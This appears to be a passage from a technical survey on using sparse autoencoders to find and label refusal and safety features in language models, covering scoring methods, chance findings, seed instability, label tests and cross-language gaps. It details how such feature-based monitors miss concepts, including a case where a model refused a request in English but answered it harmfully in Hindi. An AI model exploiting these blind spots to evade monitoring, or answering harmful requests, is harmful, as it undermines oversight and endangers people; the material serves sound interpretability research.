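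This can happen because the training objective adds up the squared error over all tokens, so a concept that appears on one token in 10,000 contributes very little to the total, however badly the SAE represents it. Weng and colleagues similarly explain that safety concepts occupy a small, rarely visited part of activation space, so fewer features fall there as the features spread out to cover the whole space more evenly. When still more features are active, many contribute to several concepts at once and become hard to interpret.

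The filter may account for some of the fall. It records only whether a feature is active on a request, not how strongly. Suppose one active token is enough to count, and tokens are independent. With 200 of 20,480 features active per token, an average feature has about a 25% chance of being active somewhere in a 30-token request. With 2,000 active, the chance is about 95%. Nearly every feature would then count as active on nearly every request, safe or unsafe, and none could pass, even if some were much stronger on the unsafe requests.

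The number of safety features also rises whenever one concept is divided among several features, so 1,160 safety features don't amount to 1,160 separate safety concepts. Weng and colleagues regard the finer detail as an advantage. Using the best settings, they trained SAEs at five layers and released 1,758 labelled safety features.

Artificial data give a cleaner test because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. They trained four types of SAE on them, each with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, the most common directions could appear about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions.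 TopK, the type Weng and colleagues used, recovered 43%.

The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent directions. In this experiment, the most common 9% of directions should account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing the rest. SAEs can fail even when every direction is equally common. In that case, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, but another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200 while still explaining about 67% of the variance.

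### Scoring features with contrast pairs

Once they have a dictionary, researchers need a score that ranks its features by their connection to the concept. Weng and colleagues start from contrast pairs. They take a text that contains a safety concept and have a language model rewrite it without that concept, keeping everything else as close as possible. For $n$ pairs, let $A$ be the number of original texts on which a feature is active and $B$ the number of rewritten ones. Then

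$$\text{precision} = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{A}{n}.$$

A feature passes if its precision is above 0.75 and its recall is above 0.2. Precision above 0.75 means the feature is active on more than three times as many originals as rewrites. A feature active on 30 of 100 originals and 8 rewrites has a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.30, so it passes. If it were active on 12 rewrites instead, its precision would be 0.71 and it would fail. Weng and colleagues keep the recall threshold low because they expect each feature to cover only part of a broad subject.

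Joad and colleagues use unpaired prompts. Their score for feature $i$ is the difference between two firing rates, where a firing rate is the share of prompts on which the feature is active:

$$\Delta_i = f_i(\text{harmful, refused}) - f_i(\text{benign, answered})$$

A feature active on 24 of 32 refused prompts and 6 of 32 answered ones scores 0.75 − 0.19 = 0.56. The comparison excludes harmful prompts that the model answered and benign prompts that it refused, so that unusual cases don't blur the result. But those are the cases that distinguish a harm feature from a refusal feature, so without them either kind can get a perfect score of 1.

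These scores ignore how strongly a feature is active. Shi and colleagues use strength instead. Their data consist of prompts with two replies, one that the annotators preferred and one that they rejected. For each feature they add up the activations over all preferred replies ($h_i^+$) and all rejected replies ($h_i^-$), and calculate

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all features. This constant stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores on very little evidence. For instance, a feature with a total of 0.1 on preferred replies and zero on rejected ones would score 1 without $C$, but only about 0.01 if $C$ is 10.

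The sign of this score is easy to misread. Shi and colleagues expect positive scores to go with safe behaviour, such as refusing. Their top feature, number 1472, has a score of 0.59, so its total activation was at least 3.9 times as high on preferred replies as on rejected ones. Yet GPT-4o, which they used to interpret the features, described it as content that involves or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory themes. This may be because refusals often mention the harm in question.

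A feature's score needs a comparison to be informative. He et al. chose candidate refusal features by how often and how strongly each one was active on a single reply, a one-sentence refusal of a request for help with hacking. Features for computer security, apologies and assistant replies in general could all rank highly on this measure.

### Scoring features by direction or estimated effect

Researchers can also rank features by how closely their directions match the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$:

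$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert}$$

Yeo and colleagues started this way, and their refusal features had an average similarity of 0.23, which is higher than random directions would give. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, one of their two models, has 2,304 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero, and the best of 16,384 random directions would reach only about 0.08. Real features aren't spread evenly in all directions, so chance matches will be somewhat better than this. The method also carries over any fault in $\mathbf{r}$, so if $\mathbf{r}$ mixes harm with refusal, the features closest to it will too.

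Attribution estimates how much each active feature contributes to a particular output. Let $m$ be the model's score for "I" as the first word of the reply minus its score for "Here". A common estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the slope of $m$ along the feature's direction:

$$a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} m)$$

If a feature has strength 2 and each unit along its direction raises $m$ by 0.3, ablating it should lower $m$ by about 0.6. This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant, which may not hold for a large change. It also depends on the choice of $m$. For example, a feature for speaking in the first person would contribute to both "I cannot" and "I would love to", but only the first is a refusal.

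This formula gives zero to any feature that is inactive on the prompt, unlike the ranking that Lee, Breck and Arditi used to find features upstream of refusal. It therefore better reflects what the model did on that prompt, but is less useful for finding features that could have caused a refusal.

### Topic and wording in the pairs

All contrast-based scores depend on the two sets of texts differing only in the concept. Weng and colleagues' examples show how hard this is to achieve, even when a language model is told to change as little of the text as possible.

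One original is a news report of an armed attack in which police shot a man dead. In the rewrite, an "incident" takes place and police injure him. The rewrite removes the violence partly by dropping the words "armed", "shot" and "dead", so a feature for any of those words would pass the filter. Another pair replaces an insult containing swear words with a polite question about somebody's behaviour, which changes the tone and vocabulary as well as the hostility. A third pair describes a shooting game, and the only change is from "terrorist organizations" to "enemy forces". Both versions keep the title "Terror Attack" and the instruction to shoot.

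None of these texts is a request for help with anything harmful. One mentions a member of a banned religious group, but the request is for a question about computer code. Its rewrite changes the group to Baptists. Features that pass a test on such pairs respond to harmful or sensitive topics. They may be unrelated to the model's judgement of a request, and the pairs contain no information about refusal.

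Unpaired prompts can differ in ways unrelated to refusal. Joad and colleagues used the same pool of benign prompts for ten of their 11 kinds of refusal. That pool came from the WildGuardMix dataset, while most of the prompts that should lead to refusal came from two other datasets. Any difference in length, punctuation or phrasing between the datasets can therefore raise a feature's score. Because the pool is shared, a feature that happens to be inactive on those benign prompts scores higher on ten lists at once. This could inflate the core of nearly 900 features that appeared on all 11 lists.

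Researchers can reduce these problems by making several kinds of rewrite. They can remove the harm but keep a suspicious word, for example by replacing "shot dead" with "shot an award-winning film", or they can paraphrase a harmful request in mild language. A topic feature and a word feature that looked identical on the original pairs will then activate on different rewrites.

### How many features pass by luck

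Even perfectly matched prompts leave a problem of numbers. Joad and colleagues worked with 32 prompts per class and a dictionary of 16,384 features. Suppose, as a worst case, that every feature is active on half of all prompts regardless of class, so that none of them carries any information. The difference between a feature's two firing rates will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

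$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{32} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{32}} = 0.125.$$

A difference of 0.375 is three standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, a useless feature has a probability of 0.00135 of exceeding this in the direction of refusal, so about 22 of 16,384 such features would look clearly associated with refusal, and another 22 with answering. The approximation is rough because 0.375 is exactly 12 prompts out of 32. An exact calculation gives, in each direction, about 13 features above that difference and about 30 at or above it.

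A researcher who looked only at the top ten would probably see ten good scores and no warning sign. Real dictionaries are less prone to this because most features are active on far fewer than half of all prompts, and a feature active on 5% of them would almost never show such a gap by chance. But larger dictionaries make the problem worse, and with 16 times as many features, about 350 would pass.

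The researcher can solve most of this problem by scoring the candidates again on held-out prompts, which were not used to choose them. Each of the 22 features that passed by chance has the same 0.00135 probability of passing again, so the expected number that pass both times is 0.03. A feature with a real association keeps most of its score on the new prompts.

However, new prompts from the same datasets can't expose a confound, because they share it. If harmful prompts are longer than harmless ones in both sets, a feature that tracks length will still pass on the new prompts.

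Random-feature controls check whether any set of features might have produced the same result. When Joad and colleagues amplified equally large sets of random features instead of their top refusal features, the effects on refusal were much weaker and less regular. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The ratings of their 100 top-scoring features clustered near 5, while those of 100 random features were spread widely. A fair control also needs random features about as active as the candidates, because features that are almost never active will have little effect on anything.

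### Missing, split and absorbed features

Even a sound selection method can't find what the dictionary represents badly. The most obvious gap is the reconstruction error. For the residual-stream SAE in the table above, the loss rose by 1.095. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct next token only about a third of its former probability on average. An SAE like this leaves out a lot that the model uses, and refusal may depend on some of it.

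For refusal, researchers can check how much of the refusal direction the features reproduce. Joad and colleagues rebuilt the direction for each kind of refusal from its top-ranked features alone. The rebuilt directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the directions computed from the activations, so at least in those SAEs, the features captured most of the refusal direction.

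Splitting happens when an SAE divides one concept among several features. In Weng and colleagues' dictionaries, adult content has separate features for video platforms, website addresses, content tags and slang, several of them with nearly identical labels. Splitting can make a selection filter miss a concept. If five features are each active on a different 20 of the 100 texts about a concept, each has a recall of 0.20. All five would fail a filter that requires recall above 0.20, although together they cover every text.

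Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature is inactive on exactly those texts where a more specific feature is active instead. Suppose the direction (1, 0) represents weapons in general, and texts about nerve gas have the activation (1, 1), which is weapons plus something specific to gas. An SAE could reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each at strength 1, or with a single feature along (1, 1) at strength 1.41. Training favours the second option, which uses fewer active features and has a lower total strength, provided the encoder learns to keep the general feature at zero on gas texts. It can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, −1), which is 1 for weapons in general and 0 for gas.

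The general feature would then activate on text about rifles and knives but not on text about nerve gas. A zero on that feature doesn't show that the model has failed to detect the danger. To avoid misreading a zero, researchers can look for harmful texts on which a candidate feature is unexpectedly inactive and check which other features are active there.

He and colleagues found that, at the same sparsity, their SAEs with 65,000 features on the attention outputs preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. They suspect that the larger SAEs broke stable features into less consistent pieces and let specific features absorb general ones, but they didn't test this.

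### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE starts training with random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this with 96 SAEs trained on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

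With 64 active features per token, 52.2% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that is about 8,550 stable features and 1,600 that are nearly specific to one training run. Both the type of SAE and its sparsity affected these percentages.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
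|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Among the TopK rows, the dictionaries with better reconstruction are again less reliable. Longer training helped, but about 8% of the features in the main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

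Removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also responded more often to fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features.

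Taken together, however, the unstable features of one SAE covered much the same region of the activation space as those of another, so they aren't pure noise. The SAEs seem to divide the same region differently. If a safety concept lies in such a region, any single feature for it depends partly on chance in training, so it is better to report a group of features.

These percentages may not hold for refusal features, since GPT-2 has no safety training. But a researcher can easily repeat the check by training a second SAE with a different seed and looking for a feature whose direction matches the candidate's. If there is none, the label describes how one SAE divides the activations and may not fit any feature in another.

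### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a trained dictionary from a partly random one. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three restricted versions. In one, the feature directions were frozen at random values. In another, the encoder weights were frozen, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

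| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The third row also shows that even in a fully trained SAE, the single best feature for a concept, such as a topic or a sentiment, was a mediocre detector of it, since guessing would score 0.50.

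"Soft-frozen" directions are much less random than the name suggests. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still gain a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start, far more than chance would produce in 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen versions are the stricter comparison, and they did worse on several tests. With frozen directions, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for editing facts from about 0.73 to around 0.6. With frozen encoders, only about 30% of the features had label accuracies above 0.7. Detection from one feature was least affected by freezing. At one setting, frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as full training.

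Korznikov and colleagues attribute the detection result to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't rule this out, because a random direction that lines up with a concept will do so on new prompts too. The association is real, but it isn't evidence that the model uses that direction.

They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and the seed study supports that reading. Two random directions almost never have a similarity of 0.7, so two dictionaries with independently frozen directions would share almost no features. More than half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' trained SAEs reappeared almost every time, which random directions can't explain. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights,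 stable features became rare, although automatic labels for the features could still score highly.

The most direct way to check a safety label with these baselines is to run the same search on the trained SAE and on a frozen one. If the best "refusal" feature in the frozen SAE separates new refused prompts from new answered ones almost as well as the best one in the trained SAE, good separation is not evidence that training found a refusal feature.

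## Writing labels and testing them on new text

A candidate feature starts as an index number, a direction and a set of texts on which it is active. To turn these into a label, most projects use two language models. One reads some of the texts and writes a description. The other uses only that description to predict the feature's activations on further texts. The label's score measures how close the predictions are to the actual activations. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even features from an untrained GPT-2 could receive high-scoring labels, so a good score needs careful interpretation.

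### From activating texts to a label

Researchers at OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 to describe single neurons, and others adapted it to SAE features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a typical version:

1. Run the language model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the feature's strength on every token and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
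2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4, with the number for each token, and ask when the feature is active.
3. Give the resulting description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the number for each token in ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted numbers and the real ones.

Researchers call the model in step 3 a simulator, because it imitates the feature using only the description.

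Weng and colleagues adapted the procedure to safety features. They collected activations on 200,000 texts, a quarter of them risky, because ordinary web text would contain too few risky examples. They also gave the labelling model texts from several levels of activation strength instead of only the strongest. To save money, they cut each test text into eight segments and had the simulator predict whether the feature was active in each, which reduced the text it generated by about 55%. Across 1,058 features, the resulting scores correlated at 0.8 with token-by-token scores. That is close enough for comparing large groups of features, but an individual label's score can differ noticeably between the two methods.

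### Scoring a label by correlation

Let $a_t$ be the feature's real strength on token $t$ and $p_t$ the predicted strength, with averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{p}$. The usual score is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real strengths, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. The scale of the predictions has no effect, so halving them all leaves the score unchanged.

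Suppose the real strengths on four tokens are 0, 8, 3, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 10, 3, 0. The averages are 2.75 and 3.25, and the correlation is about 53.25 / 53.42, or 0.997.

If we add four tokens on which the feature is inactive, and the simulator predicts 0, 9, 0, 0 for them because one of the words fits the label, the correlation over all eight tokens falls to about 0.68. If instead the real strength on that word were 9 and the simulator predicted 0, the correlation would be about 0.59. Both mistakes lower the score, but the score doesn't show which one occurred.

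The first four tokens alone did not reveal the problem, so the choice of test texts matters a great deal. In the four-step procedure above, the feature's activation must vary within every fragment, even the random ones, because the correlation is undefined when activation is constant. The procedure therefore never tests the label on a fragment where the feature is inactive throughout. As a result, a label that is much too broad, such as "requests" for a feature that is active only on refused requests, can still score well.

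### Detection and fuzzing

Other scoring methods use yes-or-no judgments instead of activation strengths. In detection, a language model reads the label and a text and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Researchers often report these judgements as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active texts judged active and the share of inactive texts judged inactive. Plain accuracy can be misleading when the two groups differ in size. With 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones, a model that always answers "active" has a plain accuracy of 0.8 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. A model that gets 18 of the 20 and 3 of the 5 right has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75.

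When the model gives a confidence rating instead of a yes or no, the usual measure is AUC (also called AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen active text gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### What a score of 0.2 means

Weng and colleagues used correlation scores to compare three labelling models on safety features from five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

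| Labelling model | Mean correlation | Labels above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | 0.19 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.33 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.29 | 72% |

The choice of labelling model matters, since the share of labels scoring above 0.2 was nearly twice as high with DeepSeek-R1 as with QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B scored low partly because it often produced repetitive or garbled descriptions when the example texts contained code. All three models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

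Weng and colleagues used 0.2 as a threshold because they judged that people could interpret the behaviour of features whose labels scored above it. This threshold is low, since predictions with a correlation of 0.2 account for only 4% of the variation (the square of the correlation), and those with a correlation of 0.33 account for about 11%.

Labels with very different faults can have nearly the same correlation with a feature's activity. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, and each token counts as either active or inactive. A broad label that predicts activity on 100 tokens, including 7 of the 10 active ones, has a correlation of 0.20, although the feature is inactive on the other 93. A narrow label that predicts activity on 10 tokens and is right about 2 has a correlation of 0.19, and it misses 8 of the 10 active tokens.

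A label that scores 0.2 is worth keeping as a hypothesis and testing further. The score is too low to show that the labelled concept is present when the feature is active, or absent when it is inactive. The 0.2 threshold doesn't apply to other projects, because scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the test texts.

### How much the test itself affects the score

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this dependence. They scored roughly 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. For each change, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score, and values near 0 mean that a feature's score in one run says almost nothing about its score in the next.

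| What changed | Correlation score | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus. Detection was the most stable score overall. The random-draw row is the most worrying, because the researchers changed only which examples they picked from the same texts. With correlation scores, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance.

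Some of the instability across text collections may be genuine, since a feature for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Average scores for whole dictionaries were much steadier, so looking only at averages can hide the problem. Anyone testing a single "refusal" label can address this by repeating the test with several samples and reporting the range of scores.

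A scorer may also answer correctly without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, including 500 random features from one of Joseph Bloom's SAEs. The active examples were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them the peak fell on the ninth token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

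The rule's score of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens were marked, because Neuronpedia doesn't store that information. When Chen assumed random marks on the inactive examples, the rule scored 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. There is also little sign that the models used the shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer. The stored scores may therefore reflect use of the labels' meaning, but a high score on these items isn't proof of that.

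A simple way to check labels is to give each feature another feature's label. Chen tried this on text windows cut at random positions. One scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right labels and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. This gap is much better evidence for the labels than the 0.331 alone, because a rule that simply predicted activity on the centre token had reached 0.732 on Neuronpedia's stored examples.

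*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter detection test. The texts for writing labels come from a different set of articles than the texts for testing them. Two language models each write labels, and each tests the other's. The test includes random texts on which the feature is inactive, and harder ones on which it is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a refusal feature, that other feature might be one for apologies. A label that describes both features equally well would do badly on the harder texts, even if it perfectly separated refusals from random web pages.

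### Two errors a label can hide

A label can be wrong because the feature activates on text that lacks the concept, or because it stays inactive on text that contains it. The usual tests are better at finding the first error than the second, because researchers choose most test texts by how strongly the feature activates on them.

The first error could arise with one of Weng and colleagues' features. Its full description mentions Chinese adult websites, but also web addresses, numbers such as 888 and ordinary programming syntax. If a dashboard shortened this to "Chinese adult content", a user might see the feature active on harmless code and mistake this for a sign of pornography.

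Even a rare error of this kind can account for most of a feature's activity if the concept is rare. Suppose a feature for refusal wording is active on 90% of texts that contain a refusal and on 2% of texts that don't, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Among 10,000 texts, 1% of which contain a refusal, the feature will be active on 90 with a refusal and 198 without one. More than two-thirds of the texts it is active on contain no refusal.

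The second error is harder to spot because an inactive feature usually doesn't appear on a live display. Weng and colleagues asked their model what 20 pornographic websites were for and recorded three features whose labels related to adult content. All three were almost inactive on the address of OnlyFans, although the model consistently described it as an adult site. Anyone watching only those features would have concluded that the model didn't recognise the site. The model may have relied on other features, or it may have connected the name only weakly with explicit content.

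To find misses like this, researchers have to start from the concept. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes tests in which a language model writes new texts that fit the label, and the researcher checks whether they activate the feature. The generated texts can be too typical. If every text for "refusal" begins with an apology, the test won't show whether the feature activates on refusals without one.

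### The same meaning in another language

Translation changes a text's words but keeps its meaning, so it is a good way to look for missed concepts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels for Gemma 3 27B using 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and converting between them changes only the letters.

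Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, which suggests that they respond to meaning. The features' labels came from Neuronpedia, and Karne used a language model to remove any feature whose label described a language or style. Karne then counted how often the remaining features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

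| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features missed the meaning in 30.1% of Serbian cases on average, about four times the rate for reworded English. They also missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. The labels did not indicate these gaps. For example, one feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three of the four versions of a sentence about a visually impaired skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

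The true difference is probably somewhat less than fourfold. Karne chose features that were active in English and Russian, which favours those languages, and describes the cross-language gaps as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. Karne also read features only at the last token of each sentence, using SAEs with about 10 to 20 active features per token. Some of the features counted as missed may have been active earlier in the sentence, or a more general feature may have taken their place.

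The miss rates tend to be lower for forms with more available text. English accounts for 40% to 45% of pages in a large public web archive, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model saw most often in training, though these web figures are only a rough guide to what Gemma was trained on.

Safety labels may have the same problem. Weng and colleagues compared activations for a request about child sexual exploitation in English and Hindi. A layer-35 feature labelled "Adult-restricted content requiring moderation" activated at 0.41 in English and 0.08 in Hindi. The model refused the English request but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi one. A threshold chosen on English text could therefore miss the same content in Hindi, though this single request doesn't show that the weaker activation caused the harmful answer.

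### Features for "reasoning" that followed vocabulary

A label can also fail within one language if the feature responds to words that usually accompany the concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for "reasoning" features, which other researchers had found by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text. The problem is very similar for refusal, because reasoning and refusal both have stock phrases.

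For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues chose the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. They then took a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature and inserted them into ordinary text without reasoning. They measured the effect as the rise in mean activation divided by the standard deviation, and called a feature sensitive if the effect was at least 0.2 and statistically significant.

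Across 22 combinations, between 45% and 90% of the features were sensitive to the inserted words. The upper end of that range includes many small effects, and Ma and colleagues counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes chance findings more likely. But in the seven model layers they studied most closely, 23% to 66% of features had large effects, of 0.8 or more.

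Features that passed this test went on to a harder one. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, studied each feature's strongest examples and guessed what it responded to. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- Texts without reasoning that contained the suspected pattern. These counted as false positives if they raised the feature above half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
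- Paraphrases of the original reasoning texts that kept the meaning but changed the wording. These counted as false negatives if the feature stayed below one-twentieth of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop once it had at least three valid examples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

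These criteria are strict. The test is designed to find exceptions, not to measure how common they are in ordinary use, so a feature that was right nearly all the time might still fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone. The results do show that a feature's ability to separate reasoning from web text, however good, is poor evidence for a "reasoning" label.

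They also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose an activation has two parts, each with a length of about 1. One is a cue, such as a stock phrase, that always points in the same direction. The other is everything else about the behaviour, which varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions. The cue then has a strength of about 1 along its direction, while the rest has a typical strength of only about 0.1 along each of its directions.

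If the directions are at right angles, an SAE with the loss described in the first section subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength and sets any strength smaller than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56% of its squared size. Nearly all the other strengths are below 0.25, so they become zero. By Ma and colleagues' formula, at most 1.4% of the squared size of the varying part remains on average.

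The calculation is idealised, since it assumes that the SAE already has the right directions and leaves out training. It still fits refusal well, because "I'm sorry, but I can't" is a stable cue, while the requests and the reasons for refusing them vary widely.

### Running the same test on a "refusal" label

In the table, "refusal" means the model's decision to refuse. The table applies if the researcher measures the feature's activation just before the model's reply and throughout it.

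| New text | Expected activity | If the result differs, suspect a feature for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose with "sorry", "cannot" and "unable" inserted | inactive | those words |
| A story in which someone turns down an invitation | inactive | refusals by anyone |
| A news report about a website's moderation rules | inactive | the topic of moderation |
| A request to translate a quoted chatbot refusal, which the model carries out | inactive | the wording of chatbot refusals |
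| A refusal reworded without an apology or "cannot" | active | stock phrases |
| A refusal in another language | active | English wording |
| A refusal to transcribe an audio file that the model can't process | active | harmful requests |

The quoted refusal is the hardest test among these texts. It has the exact wording of a real refusal and the format of a real conversation, but the model is complying with the request. A feature for refusal wording will be active on the quotation and its translation, while a feature for the decision to refuse should not be.

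Paraphrasing the reply tests a label about wording, because it shows whether the feature follows the meaning of a refusal or particular phrases. For a label about the decision to refuse, it is more useful to paraphrase the request and check that the model still refuses, since a drop in the feature's activation could otherwise reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

The researcher should fix thresholds before looking at the results. If a feature's maximum activation on the original refusals is 12, then under the reasoning study's thresholds, an activation above 6 on text that doesn't fit the label would be a false positive, and one below 0.6 on text that does fit would be a false negative. Values in between are also worth recording, since a live display would show a feature with a strength of 3 as active.

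Error rates are more informative than a few striking exceptions, but estimating them requires more texts than people tend to use. If a feature is inactive on all of 20 news reports about moderation, its true false-positive rate on such reports could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 reports and no false positives, that limit falls to about 3%. As a control, the researcher should also test the label of a simple feature, such as one for a single word, to make sure that some label can pass the test.

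A failed test often leads to a better label. If the feature is active on quoted refusals and invitations but not on reworded ones, "English refusal phrases" is a useful and accurate label. It would still be a mistake to infer from the feature that the model is about to refuse without comparing the feature's activity with the model's behaviour.

### Adding counterexamples and more than one description

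The simplest improvement is to also show the labelling model texts that don't activate the feature. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) write each label from ten random texts that activate the feature and ten that don't. They use SAE features to find differences between collections of documents. Because existing labels can be poor, they relabel the 200 features that differ most between collections, then have a language model check the documents for each proposed difference.

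They tested the method on collections with known differences. A language model rated how well the top five features matched those differences, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of writing. These scores are encouraging, but they measure how well the features reveal differences, so it is still unknown how much the counterexamples contributed.

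Random counterexamples probably help little with safety labels. A random web page is unlikely to mention refusal, moderation or harm, so even a vague label will exclude it. Near misses, such as the false positives from the refusal test, should be more useful. If the labelling model is given a quoted refusal that activates the feature and a news report about moderation that doesn't, it should be more likely to choose "refusal phrases" over "content moderation".

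Jiang and colleagues also found that only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in the SAE that the company Goodfire provides for Llama 3.3 70B had published labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. If so, a search of the labels for a dangerous topic could return nothing even though the SAE had a feature for it.

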